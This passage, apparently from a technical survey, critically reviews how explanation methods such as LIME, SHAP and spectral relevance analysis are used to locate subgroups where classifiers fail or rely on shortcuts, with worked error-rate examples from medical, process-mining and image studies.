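For a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute attribution but second by range, because a few people had unusually high losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute attribution (0.73) but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week had a much lower mean (0.43) but was in the top three for 34%.

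These differences are useful clues, since a feature with a modest mean and a large range must matter a lot in at least one case. However, none of the summaries identifies which cases, and each has a weakness. A single extreme case can produce a large range. The typical range avoids this by dropping the most extreme 5% at each end, but this can also remove a subgroup with support below 5% entirely.

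Seven of the developers saw all four rankings, and five of them looked for features on which the rankings disagreed. One of the five, using a mortality risk model, found a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, a hardly plausible value that was probably missing or entered wrongly. The developers also became less certain about what the model had learned, as the researchers had hoped, but they worried about how long such comparisons would take.

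If the analyst already has a group in mind, averaging within it removes most of the dilution. In the blood-pressure example, the mean absolute value is 0.40 inside the subgroup and 0.02 outside it. The SHAP software can draw separate bars for chosen groups, such as men and women. It can also form groups automatically, using a decision tree that splits the data where the SHAP values differ most. On the income data, a split into two groups separated people with high capital gains from people with low ones.

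Such a split identifies people for whom the model relies on different features, which may be fine, since capital gains are a sensible reason to predict a high income. To find where a model does badly, an analyst needs averages that involve its performance. *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional* (2026) trains a second model to predict how well the classifier performs around each case, then ranks features by the second model's mean absolute SHAP values. A high average means that a feature helps to predict where the classifier does well or badly, so this ranking is much more relevant to finding subgroup failures. The paper checks the second model's predictions by splitting an external test set at the median predicted performance and measuring the classifier's AUC in each half.

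### The experiments of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether a few explanations could help someone judge a model, first with simulated users and then with people. For the simulation, they added ten artificial words to a set of product reviews. In the training and validation data, each word was weakly informative because it appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of both. They trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points but whose test accuracy differed by at least five points.

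The simulated user distrusted any artificial word that appeared in the explanations shown, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on such words. Over 800 runs, this user picked the better forest most often with SP-LIME. SP-LIME's advantage over LIME explanations chosen at random was greatest when the user saw few explanations. The simulation assumes that a person will recognise every irrelevant word on sight.

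The human experiments used the two classifiers of newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism described earlier. The original classifier had higher test accuracy than the other but did worse on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). Crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six documents, with six words shown per explanation, and chose the classifier they expected to work better in the real world. Each combination of explanation method and selection method had 100 workers. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* reports that 75% chose correctly with randomly picked LIME explanations, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Ribeiro and colleagues report a large improvement with SP-LIME.

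Other crowd workers tried to repair the original classifier by marking words for deletion. Ten people each saw ten explanations of ten words, and the researchers retrained the classifier once for each person, without the words that person had marked. Five new people then worked on each of the ten resulting classifiers, and five more on each of the next 50, which produced 250 classifiers after three rounds. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know about this test. SP-LIME again did better than random selection, and led people to remove an average of 200 words instead of 157. Each sequence of three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work and required no knowledge of machine learning.

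The flaws in both sets of experiments were widespread, however. Each artificial word appeared in about 15% of the reviews used for training, and "Posting" appeared in 22% of the newsgroup training examples. The square-root score works best in these conditions, because the feature that the analyst needs to see is also common. The experiments therefore don't show whether SP-LIME would help with a flaw that affects 1% of cases.

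In the paper's best-known experiment, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other images, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. The researchers then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors were a husky on snow and a wolf without it. The students answered questions about the classifier, saw the same ten images with LIME explanations, and answered again.

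| | Before the explanations | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably account for most of this change, but the experiment had no comparison group that looked at the images twice without them. Nearly half of the students had already suspected the background, because the ten images included both kinds of error. The study also didn't include a sound classifier, so we can't tell whether the students would have kept trusting one.

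More importantly, the researchers built the classifier to fail in one visible way. The shortcut determined almost every prediction, filled a large part of each picture, and was easy to name. The researchers also chose the ten images, so the students did not have to find the cases that would expose the problem. Later studies have tested people on shortcuts they were not told about, and the results were less encouraging.

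## Extracting failure regions from the explanations of misclassified cases

SP-LIME and the average SHAP value summarise a model without using the true labels. An analyst looking for errors can instead explain the misclassified cases and note which feature values recur. Two groups of researchers have turned this idea into a procedure, one for a model that detects sepsis and the other for models that predict how a business process will end.

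### Recurring ranges in a sepsis model

Salimiparsa, Parmar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Poor Performance Regions of Black Boxes*, trained a classifier to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. They used LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, and data from eICU, a public database of intensive-care patients. The inputs were each patient's gender, systolic and diastolic blood pressure, heart rate, respiration rate and blood oxygen. The researchers resampled the vital signs to one reading every five minutes, then added rolling means, standard deviations and earlier readings as features. The model's recall, the share of sepsis cases it detected, was 0.93 in-sample and 0.81 out-of-sample.

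They then looked for regions where the model did badly.

1. Run LIME on every misclassified case.
2. Collect the feature ranges that are important in each explanation.
3. Keep the ranges that recur across the errors.
4. Count the correct and misclassified cases in each remaining range, and calculate its error rate.

The fourth step comes from *Beyond Average Performance* (Torgo, Azevedo and Areosa, 2021), which draws a chart for each feature with one bar per range of values. Each bar shows the share of correct predictions and of each kind of error. Salimiparsa and colleagues found these charts too cluttered for a model with many features, so they used LIME to choose which ranges to plot. The error rates still come from the labels, not from LIME.

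The paper charts its error rates, but the text doesn't name any of the ranges or give their rates. It also omits the overall error rate, which is needed to calculate a divergence. Recall can't replace it because recall ignores false alarms. The paper doesn't specify how large a weight has to be to count as important, or how often a range has to recur.

Two comparisons are missing, the first of which is with a baseline search. The researchers had the labels, so they could have calculated the error rate in every range of every feature and checked whether LIME had identified the worst ones. A hundred features with four ranges each would need only 400 error rates. Other methods, such as the one in *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (2021), find combinations of values from the errors without using explanations. Without a baseline, nobody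 can tell whether LIME helped or missed a worse range.

The second is a test on fresh data. Salimiparsa and colleagues apply their method to both training and test data, but report no check on cases that weren't used to choose the ranges. A range that recurs among the errors by chance will also tend to have a high error rate in the same cases. The five-minute readings could make this worse, because a patient the model misclassifies for ten hours would add 120 nearly identical errors. The paper doesn't say whether it counts readings or patients.

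If the researchers kept LIME's default quartiles, the ranges were also wide. A range's error rate cannot be higher than the overall error rate divided by the share of cases the range contains, so with an overall error rate of 10%, no quartile could have an error rate above about 40%. A small group of patients for whom the model is nearly always wrong would raise the error rate of a whole quartile only slightly.

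### Errors need a denominator

A more basic problem with Step 3 is that a range can recur among the errors simply because it is common, as in the earlier example of low blood pressure. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and an analyst explains all 1,000. Range R is important in 80 of the errors and 720 of the correct cases. Range S is important in 15 of the errors and 5 of the correct cases.

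| | Errors | Correct cases | Share of all errors | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Range R important | 80 | 720 | 80% | 10% |
| Range S important | 15 | 5 | 15% | 75% |
| All cases | 100 | 900 | 100% | 10% |

An analyst who reads only the explanations of errors will see R in 80 of them and S in 15, and will probably report R. But predictions where R is important have exactly the average error rate, while three-quarters of those where S is important are wrong. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) distinguish a group's error rate from its error coverage, which is the share of all errors that fall in the group. Searching the errors for recurring ranges selects for high error coverage, so it favours any feature the model uses often.

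A chart by Torgo and colleagues shows the errors of a naive Bayes model that classified 675 breast tumours as benign or malignant and got 16 wrong, an error rate of 2.4%. One of the model's features is a score from 1 to 10 for the nucleoli (small structures inside the cell nucleus). The most errors, four, occurred at a score of 1, but 426 tumours had that score, so the error rate there was only 0.9%. The model misclassified two of the 16 tumours with a score of 7, or 12.5%, though two errors are too few to prove much.

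Torgo and colleagues nevertheless call a score of 1 a red flag, because every malignant tumour the model mistook for benign had that score. They could be right, since missing a cancer is the worse error. The relevant rate is the share of malignant tumours with a score of 1 that the model missed, but their chart cannot show this because it combines correct predictions for benign and malignant tumours.

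The problem also arises with LIME itself. Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2019), in *Why Does My Model Fail?*, used it to explain monthly sales forecasts for a Dutch retailer's stores. They classed an error as large if it was unusually far above the others, as 4% were, and compared the five most important features in these forecasts with the top five in the rest. Advertising costs ranked first in both groups, at 18.8% for large errors and 18.7% for the rest. (The paper describes these percentages as shares of forecasts, but they are too small for that and fit shares of all top-five places.) The other main features were also nearly the same. An analyst who saw only the large errors might have blamed advertising costs, even though they were just as prominent in the good forecasts.

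Lucic and colleagues then looked at the values of these features instead of their names. For each forecast, they changed the five features at random and recorded the range of values that gave a prediction reasonably close to the true sales. All five features were outside these ranges in 48% of the large errors and 24% of the other forecasts. Because only 4% of all forecasts had large errors, these figures imply that the rate was still only about 7.7% among forecasts with all five features out of range. The ranges also can't be used to warn of errors in advance, because calculating them requires the true sales figure.

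### Frequent value sets and the M-score

Rizzi, Di Francescomarino and colleagues (2023), in *Explain, Adapt and Retrain*, avoid much of this problem by explaining the correct predictions too. They work on predictive process monitoring, in which a model predicts the outcome of a process, such as an insurance claim, from its first few events. Their model is a random forest that predicts one of two outcomes, such as "accepted" or "rejected".

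They divide each dataset into four parts: 48% for training, 16% for tuning the model, 16% for finding its errors (the feedback set) and 20% for the final test. The procedure after this split has five steps.

1. Run SHAP on every case in the feedback set, and keep the most influential feature-value pairs, such as "customer type = gold".
2. Sort the cases into the four cells of the confusion matrix: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.
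3. In each cell, find the sets of pairs that often appear together in the explanations. The paper calls these frequent explanation itemsets.
4. Rank the sets by how well they distinguish errors from correct predictions, and keep the best k.
5. Randomise the values in the error sets in the training data, and retrain the model.

In an earlier version of the procedure, which Rizzi, Di Francescomarino and Maggi (2020) described in *Explainability in Predictive Process Monitoring*, a user had to choose the sets. The 2023 version replaces the user with a formula called the M-score. For a set of feature-value pairs i, it is

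M(i) = |W ∩ Tᵢ| / |W| − |C ∩ Tᵢ| / |C|

where W is the set of wrong predictions, C is the set of correct ones, and Tᵢ is the set of cases that have all the values in i. The M-score is therefore the share of errors that match i minus the share of correct cases that match it. Rizzi and colleagues calculate it separately for positive and negative predictions, so they compare false positives with true positives. This is sensible, because a model may give similar reasons for all its positive predictions. They also use the same formula to find sets that distinguish positive predictions from negative ones.

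If we apply the formula to the 1,000-case example, counting the cases where each range is important, the ranking reverses:

M(R) = 80/100 − 720/900 = 0

M(S) = 15/100 − 5/900 ≈ 0.14

The M-score has a simple relation to the measures defined at the start. If e is the overall error rate, then

M = support × divergence / (e × (1 − e))

For S, this is 0.02 × 0.65 / 0.09, which is again about 0.14. A group thus gets a high score when it contains many more errors than average for its size, so a large group with a slightly raised error rate can outrank a small one where the model is usually wrong. For example, if a third range, T, is important in 50 errors and 250 correct cases, its error rate is only 16.7%, but its M-score is 0.22. T outranks S because it has 20 more errors than an average group of 300, while S has 13 more than an average group of 20.

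Putting T first makes sense for someone who wants to raise overall accuracy, as Rizzi and colleagues do. Someone looking for the people a model serves worst would want S first. Singla and colleagues rank groups by error rate multiplied by error coverage, which gives S 0.11 and T 0.08. R also gets 0.08, even though its error rate is only average. To exclude such groups, they also require a group's error rate to exceed the overall rate by a chosen margin.

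### Planted errors and real processes

The retraining step is meant to weaken the wrong associations without damaging the right ones. Rizzi and colleagues leave a training case unchanged if it matches a description of correct predictions. If it matches a description of errors instead, they replace the suspect values at random. For instance, they replace "silver" in a customer's record with a random choice of regular, silver, gold or VIP.

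They first tested this on 4,800 simulated insurance claims. In each of three tests, they labelled the training data using a distorted version of the correct rule, so that the model would learn a known mistake. They measured performance with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes.

| Correct rule for a positive case | Rule in the training data | Found among the errors | Macro F1 before | After |
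| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim accepted at any point | Claim accepted as the fifth event | Claim accepted as the fourth event | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Under 60 and a gold customer | Under 60 and a gold or silver customer | Silver customer | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Claim accepted at any point | Claim accepted, and no questionnaire after the medical history check | Rules about the order of the questionnaire, history check and acceptance | 0.59 | 0.70 |

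The procedure found a recognisable part of each planted mistake, and retraining helped every time, but the descriptions are incomplete. In the second test, the mistake affects silver customers under 60, but none of the three highest-ranked sets mentions age. An analyst who took "silver customers" as the failing subgroup would also include those over 60, for whom the two rules agree. This may be because the data record exact ages, and a single age such as 33 is too rare to form a frequent set.

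The researchers then used five real event logs to make seven datasets: two on cancer treatment at a Dutch hospital, two on building permits, one on manufacturing and two on sepsis patients. They encoded each dataset in three ways, which gave 21 comparisons. When they kept the three best sets per ranking (k = 3), macro F1 rose in 19 comparisons and stayed the same in two, with a median gain of 0.06. Across all the settings they report (k = 3, 5 and 10), macro F1 rose in 55 of 63 comparisons and fell in four.

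The largest gain, on one encoding of a building-permit log, is also the least convincing. Macro F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.97 at k = 3 and k = 10 but stayed at 0.43 at k = 5. About 20% of the cases in this log are positive, so a model that always predicted "negative" would score about 0.45. The original forest had probably learned almost nothing from this encoding, although forests trained on the other two encodings scored 0.89 and 0.92 without any shuffling. Retraining may simply have fixed a failed training run.

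The other gains are more consistent, but the researchers did not run a control that shuffled randomly chosen features, or one that retrained the model without shuffling. Noise in the training data can reduce overfitting by itself, so the gains do not prove that SHAP identified the causes of the errors. Some of the datasets are also very small. The manufacturing log has 220 cases, which leaves about 35 in the feedback set and 44 in the test set.

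A higher macro F1 also does not show where the original model failed. Rizzi and colleagues list the sets they found only for the simulated claims, and they don't measure any set's error rate on the test data. They could have done so, since the test cases played no part in choosing the sets.

### Important values and values that are merely present

A feature value can be present in a case without being important to the prediction. In the 1,000-case example, range S is important in 20 cases. Suppose S is "heart rate above 110", 200 patients have such a heart rate, and the model misclassifies ten of the 180 for whom S is not important.

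| | Cases | Errors | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart rate above 110, and important | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Heart rate above 110, but not important | 180 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Everyone with a heart rate above 110 | 200 | 25 | 12.5% |

If the analyst warns doctors about patients with a heart rate above 110, the warning applies to a group with an error rate of 12.5%, not 75%. The M-score of Rizzi and colleagues avoids this confusion by counting every case that has the values, even though the sets of values come from explanations. Salimiparsa and colleagues must also have counted by value in their fourth step, because they ran LIME only on misclassified cases and so had no explanations for the correctly classified ones.

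The 20 patients may still form a real problem group. An analyst could run LIME on each new patient and issue a warning whenever a high heart rate is important in the explanation, since LIME doesn't need the true label. But membership of this group would depend on LIME's settings as well as on the patient. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares LIME and SHAP on 120 cases, with numerical features both in their original form and divided into bins. LIME's attributions changed between the two forms while its surrogate's R² stayed almost constant, so an analyst could not have detected the change from R².

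The analyst would do better to find out what separates the 20 patients from the other 180. If most of the 20 also have low blood pressure, "heart rate above 110 and low blood pressure" is a subgroup that a doctor can recognise without LIME, and the analyst can measure the classifier's error rate on new patients in that subgroup.

Combining all the important ranges from one explanation tends to produce a region that is too small. In an example from *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025), a rule made from a LIME explanation contains 14 ranges and covers 2% of cases, while the Anchors rule contains two ranges and covers 20%.

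Measures of a rule's quality can also mislead. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) turns SHAP values for heart recordings into ranges and reports each rule's confidence, which is the share of matching recordings that get the same predictions from the model as the original recording. Like an anchor's precision, confidence measures agreement with the model's predictions, not with the true labels.

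### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Several recent studies explain individual errors without measuring an error rate. *Gallstone disease classification using SLOA-optimized CatBoost classifier with explainable AI* applies LIME to two misclassified patients and concludes that the explanations help identify the root cause of the errors. In *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), a neural network wrongly classified a patient as high-risk, and LIME attributed the prediction to an age over 75 and a history of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The researchers ran LIME 20 times per patient to reduce random variation in the explanation, but this can't show whether the model is wrong more often about patients over 75 with atrial fibrillation. Predicting high risk from these two features may be a sound rule that happened to fail for this patient.

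Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, explain selected successes and failures of a model that detects toxic comments. Of 4,000 test comments, the model correctly flagged 196 as toxic, wrongly flagged 118 and missed 120 toxic ones. They conclude that false alarms often come from a single trigger word, such as a swear word or a political term. This is plausible, but explicit insults also dominate their SHAP explanations of correctly flagged comments. False alarms made up 38% of all flagged comments. To show that trigger words define a failure region, Dhara and Sheth would need to find a clearly higher share among the flagged comments that contain such words, but they did not count those comments.

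In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) trained three language models to detect phishing and spam, either on one collection of formal business emails or on three varied collections together. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, had an F1 of 0.78 when trained and tested on the business emails, and 0.66 when trained and tested on the combined collections. They then used SHAP and the model's attention patterns to look for the reasons. Measuring performance first is safer because the evidence that the model does badly doesn't depend on the explanations.

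*Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional*, which the previous section described, applies the same order to subgroups that nobody defined in advance. The paper examines PREVENT, a model of cardiovascular risk, using data from 17,748 participants in an American health survey. According to the SHAP values, PREVENT's performance varied most with education, age, sex, smoking and high blood pressure. On held-out survey data, its AUC was 0.78 in the half where it was predicted to perform worse and 0.88 in the other half.

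The paper then repeats the comparison on 355,122 people in the UK Biobank, a step that neither the sepsis study nor the work on business processes includes. The AUCs there were 0.76 and 0.71, but the abstract does not specify which belongs to which half. If they are in the same order as the survey results, PREVENT did better in the half where the method had predicted it would do worse.

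## Clustering explanations to find groups the model treats alike

Counting feature values works for tables and event logs but not for images, whose pixels have no fixed meaning. An analyst can instead compare whole explanations and cluster the similar ones. The model probably classified the inputs in a cluster for similar reasons, so a cluster may reveal a shortcut or a subgroup in which the model does badly. The analyst can examine a few clusters instead of thousands of explanations, and doesn't have to guess the problem in advance.

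### Spectral Relevance Analysis

The best-known method of this kind is Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but got its answers from its trainer's reactions. Some researchers use the name for any model that relies on a shortcut.

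SpRAy works on one class of images at a time.

1. Compute a heatmap for each image, showing how much each pixel contributed to the model's output.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size. The researchers used a grid of 20 × 20 cells and added up the contributions in each cell.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most like it, which produces a graph.
4. Work out from the graph how many clusters there are, and assign each heatmap to one.
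5. Look at the images and heatmaps in each cluster.

The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from a neural network's output and works backwards. It divides the relevance of each neuron j among the neurons i that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions zᵢⱼ:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ ) · Rⱼ

At the end, every pixel has a relevance, and these add up to the model's output.

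In the third step, the researchers set wᵢⱼ to 1 if either heatmap i or j is among the other's k nearest neighbours, and to 0 otherwise. They set k to the logarithm of the number of heatmaps. The fourth step uses the graph's Laplacian matrix, L = D − W, where W contains the links wᵢⱼ and D has each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal. The number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of completely separate clusters.

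| Links | Eigenvalues of L |
| --- | --- |
| A, B and C all linked to one another; D, E and F all linked to one another | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| The same, plus a link between C and D | 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3, 4.56 |

The first graph has two zeros and so two clusters. The extra link in the second graph joins everything together, which leaves a single zero, but the jump from 0.44 to 3 after the second eigenvalue still points to two clusters. This jump is called the eigengap. If the clusters overlap heavily, there is no clear jump, and the analyst has to choose the number of clusters some other way. (The researchers used a normalised version of L so that they could compare classes of different sizes.)

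### Copyright tags and padded borders

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network and the other an older type of model based on Fisher vectors, which summarise local patterns in an image. Their average precision on horses was almost the same, at 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector model, so the test results gave no reason to suspect either of a fault.

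The Fisher vector model's heatmaps for horses formed four clusters. In one, the model responded to a horse and rider, and in another to hurdles and other show-jumping equipment. In the remaining two, it responded to a copyright tag at the bottom of about a fifth of the horse photographs. Removing the tag from one of these photographs stopped the model from recognising the horse, and adding it to a picture of a sports car made the model classify the car as a horse.

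The photographs formed only one dense cluster, and so did the neural network's heatmaps. The four clusters therefore reflect how the Fisher vector model used the photographs rather than how they look. The tag probably produced two clusters because one contains portrait images and the other landscape images, which puts the tag in different cells of the grid. A shortcut that appeared in a different place in every picture would be much harder to find this way.

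The aeroplane result is better evidence for clustering than the famous horse tag, which the researchers already knew about from looking at individual heatmaps. The neural network needed square inputs, so the software filled the space above and below a wide photograph by repeating its border pixels. For a plane in flight, this usually added uniform blue bands. One cluster of aeroplane heatmaps highlighted these bands, a pattern the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by eye. When they changed the padding, every alternative they tried lowered the network's average "aeroplane" score on photographs of aeroplanes, and random noise lowered it the most. Uniform sky-blue padding raised the "aeroplane" score on photographs of other objects.

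The researchers chose which classes to inspect by comparing the eigenvalues of all 20. That is impractical for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) automate this step by clustering each class's heatmaps in several ways and scoring how far apart the clusters are relative to the spread inside them. They rank the classes for inspection by the average score, τ, which measures how distinct a model's ways of recognising a class are. The score uses no information about errors.

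### Clusters in tabular data

Clustering is simpler with tabular data because each case's attributions are already a list of numbers in a fixed order. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* uses the simulated dataset from the discussion of signed averages to test whether clustering SHAP values can recover groups that are invisible in the data. The dataset has 1,500 cases and ten features, of which the first two matter most. A case tends to belong to Class 1 if both are positive, to Class 2 if both are negative, and to Class 3 if they have opposite signs, which can happen in two ways.

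A two-dimensional plot of the raw data showed no clusters. For each of three models (a decision tree, boosted trees and a neural network), the SHAP values formed four main clusters: one for Class 1, one for Class 2 and two for Class 3. The two Class 3 clusters matched the two routes. The models' test accuracy ranged from 0.89 to 0.96.

This is a favourable case because it has only two important features and a sharp boundary between the routes. The decision tree's values also formed many small clusters that corresponded to individual leaves, so some of the structure comes from the type of model. The plots also rely on UMAP, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions and can produce clusters where none exist.

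Neither Class 3 cluster is a failure. The clusters reflect two valid ways of predicting the same class, and the neural network found 94% of the Class 3 cases, compared with 97% and 96% for the other two classes.

### Similar reasons and different error rates

Clustering groups cases by the apparent reasons for their predictions, without using the true labels, so a cluster's error rate can be high, average or low. It was low in the horse example, where the Fisher vector model's recall was considerably higher for photographs with the tag than for those without.

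Suppose a test set has 200 photographs of horses, 40 of them with a tag, and the model misses 2 of the tagged horses and 48 of the other 160. The miss rate is 5% in the tagged cluster and 25% overall, so an analyst who looks only for clusters with high error rates will overlook the tagged cluster, which reveals the shortcut. The failures are among the horses without a tag and among tagged pictures of other things, which the test set may not contain. To find them, the analyst has to recognise the tag as a shortcut and then work out where relying on it would give the wrong answer.

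The opposite problem occurs when a model's errors have the same explanations as its correct predictions. In the example by Walraven and colleagues, the classifier failed where y was high but used only x, so clusters of its explanations can differ only in x. If x and y are unrelated, every cluster will have an error rate of about 9%, the same as the whole dataset, however many clusters the analyst makes.

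A measured error rate can't replace the explanation, either. The neural network in the horse study had higher recall on photographs with hurdles, but its heatmaps highlighted the horses and the riders' knees rather than the hurdles. Many of these photographs showed a horse from the front in mid-jump, a pose the network recognised especially well. The higher recall alone might have suggested that the network relied on the hurdles.

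Even when we know why a model made a decision, it can be hard to tell whether the reason is a bad one. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*. Skull-stripping, a common preparation step, removes everything outside the brain from a scan. The researchers used 990 scans from 159 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 people without it, matched by age and sex. They prepared the scans in eight ways, with or without skull-stripping and either in full greyscale or in black and white at one of three thresholds. They trained the same kind of network up to 30 times on each version, then compared what the networks had learned using LRP heatmaps, measures of heatmap similarity, and spectral clustering.

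| Scans | Mean accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Whole head, greyscale | 71.1% |
| Skull-stripped, greyscale | 81.6% |
| Skull-stripped, black and white (highest threshold) | 81.6% |

The networks did just as well without the shades of grey, so they can't have needed the contrast between grey and white matter, which changes in Alzheimer's disease. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on the outline of the brain that skull-stripping creates, which they call a shortcut. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is debatable. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and the outline may show this, so part of what the networks learned could be medically sound. Measuring the error rate among patients whose brains have shrunk very little would be one way to settle the question.

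### Adding accuracy to the clusters

Xuan, Ono and colleagues (2024) built *AttributionScanner*, an interactive tool that displays each cluster's accuracy next to its explanation. It needs class labels to calculate accuracy, but no metadata (recorded properties such as a photograph's background). Domino also works without metadata, but it uses a general-purpose vision-language model to describe its groups, and Xuan and colleagues argue that such descriptions can be wrong for specialised images.

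The tool doesn't cluster heatmaps directly. An image network represents a picture as a grid of feature vectors Fᵢⱼ, one for each region. A heatmap method called Grad-CAM gives each region a weight Wᵢⱼ, and the weights add up to 1. The tool then describes the whole picture by the weighted average:

F_W = Σ Wᵢⱼ · Fᵢⱼ

Two pictures have similar averages if the regions that influenced their predictions have similar representations in the network. The average doesn't depend on where these regions are, so the tool could group pictures with the same copyright tag even if the tag appears in different places.

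The tool reduces these vectors to two dimensions and clusters them, increasing the number of clusters until the members of each are sufficiently alike. It summarises each cluster with a synthetic picture of the features its members share. When a user marks a cluster as relying on a relevant or an irrelevant feature, the tool scores each of the other clusters from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to have the same problem, based on its closeness to the marked cluster.

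Ten machine-learning experts tried the tool on two classifiers. The first predicted whether people in celebrity portraits had grey hair, with 98.0% accuracy. One of its 50 clusters had only 72.4% accuracy, a divergence of about 26 percentage points, and its heatmaps highlighted the background. The paper doesn't give this cluster's size, so its support is unknown. In another cluster, the apparent errors were mislabelled pictures, which a high error rate alone would not have revealed.

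The second classifier distinguished waterbirds from landbirds in Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out and pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of each type had the matching background, water or land. The experts found clusters in which the classifier used the background to identify the bird, including one with many waterbirds on land that were labelled as landbirds. The experts already knew that the classifier probably relied on backgrounds, although the study asked them to proceed as if they didn't, so their results are a poor test of whether the tool helps people discover a shortcut.

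Xuan and colleagues then added random noise to the highlighted regions of images in the suspect clusters and retrained both classifiers. To measure how much each classifier relied on relevant features, they compared its accuracy when noise covered the irrelevant regions with its accuracy when noise covered the relevant ones. A larger gap indicates more reliance on relevant features.

| | Grey hair: accuracy | Grey hair: gap | Waterbirds: accuracy | Waterbirds: gap |
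| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original classifier | 98.0% | −0.4 points | 85.7% | 0.2 points |
| Retrained, using clusters marked by experts | 98.0% | 1.1 points | 89.6% | 6.6 points |
| Retrained, using the tool's scores as well | 98.1% | 2.1 points | 90.4% | 9.5 points |

The gap was almost certain to increase somewhat, because retraining exposes the classifier to the same kind of noise as the test. The gain of nearly five points in ordinary accuracy on Waterbirds is more convincing, but the study had no control that retrained the classifier without noise, or with noise in randomly chosen clusters. The researchers could also have tested the repair directly by reporting the error rate for waterbirds on land before and after retraining, since Waterbirds records every bird's background.

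Eight of the ten experts strongly agreed that the tool helps to validate models. They didn't compare it with another tool, so we can't tell from their answers whether the explanations made weak clusters easier to find than a plain list of accuracies would have.

### A test with known groups

Delzer and Bender (2026) ran the most thorough test of SpRAy in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Several methods for correcting a model that relies on a shortcut require a label for each training image showing whether the shortcut is present. These labels rarely exist, so the researchers tried to obtain them by clustering explanations. They used five datasets for which they already had the correct shortcut labels.

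| Dataset | Task | Shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squares | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer metastases? | Colour cast of the hospital's images |
| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle at an early or a growing stage? | Size of the follicle |

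Each of the first four datasets has two versions, with 1,000 images each for training and validation combined. In the symmetric version, the shortcut gives the right answer for 98% of each class, so the four combinations of class and shortcut have 490, 10, 10 and 490 images. In the asymmetric version, one class is split 250 to 250 and the other 490 to 10. Each group of ten has eight training images and two validation images. Follicles is a real dataset of 1,507 images, used unmodified, and its smallest group has 117 images.

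The networks trained on these data failed badly on some subgroups. For symmetric Squares, accuracy was 97.5% on the validation images, which contain the same shortcut, but only 1.8% in the worst group of the test set.

Delzer and Bender obtained usable labels from SpRAy for five of the nine versions: both versions of Squares, symmetric Smiling, asymmetric Camelyon17, and Follicles. The next table covers the groups of ten, the subgroups where the models fail.

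| Dataset | True size of each small group | Images SpRAy assigned to it | Of these, correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squares, symmetric | 10 and 10 | 10 and 11 | 10 and 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 10 and 10 | 30 and 12 | 6 and 7 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 10 | 11 | 9 |

The labels for Squares were nearly perfect. For Smiling, 24 of the 30 images in one supposed group didn't belong there. In Camelyon17's evenly split class, only 71% and 65% of the labels in the two groups were correct, compared with 50% for guessing, though the dataset looks better in the table. In Follicles, the share of correct labels ranged from 63% to 97% across the four groups. For Blond, the researchers found no usable clusters in either version.

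Part of the explanation is that the groups are small. If a class has 500 heatmaps, the setting that Lapuschkin and colleagues recommend links each one to about six neighbours. Ten images can form a separate cluster only if all six neighbours of each one are among the other nine. This is plausible when the shortcut is a bright background, but not when it is gender, which a network has to recognise from hairstyle, make-up, beard and face shape together. The horse tag was much easier to find, since it was either present or absent and appeared in a fifth of the class rather than 2%. In Smiling, by contrast, every picture had a watermark, and only its opacity varied.

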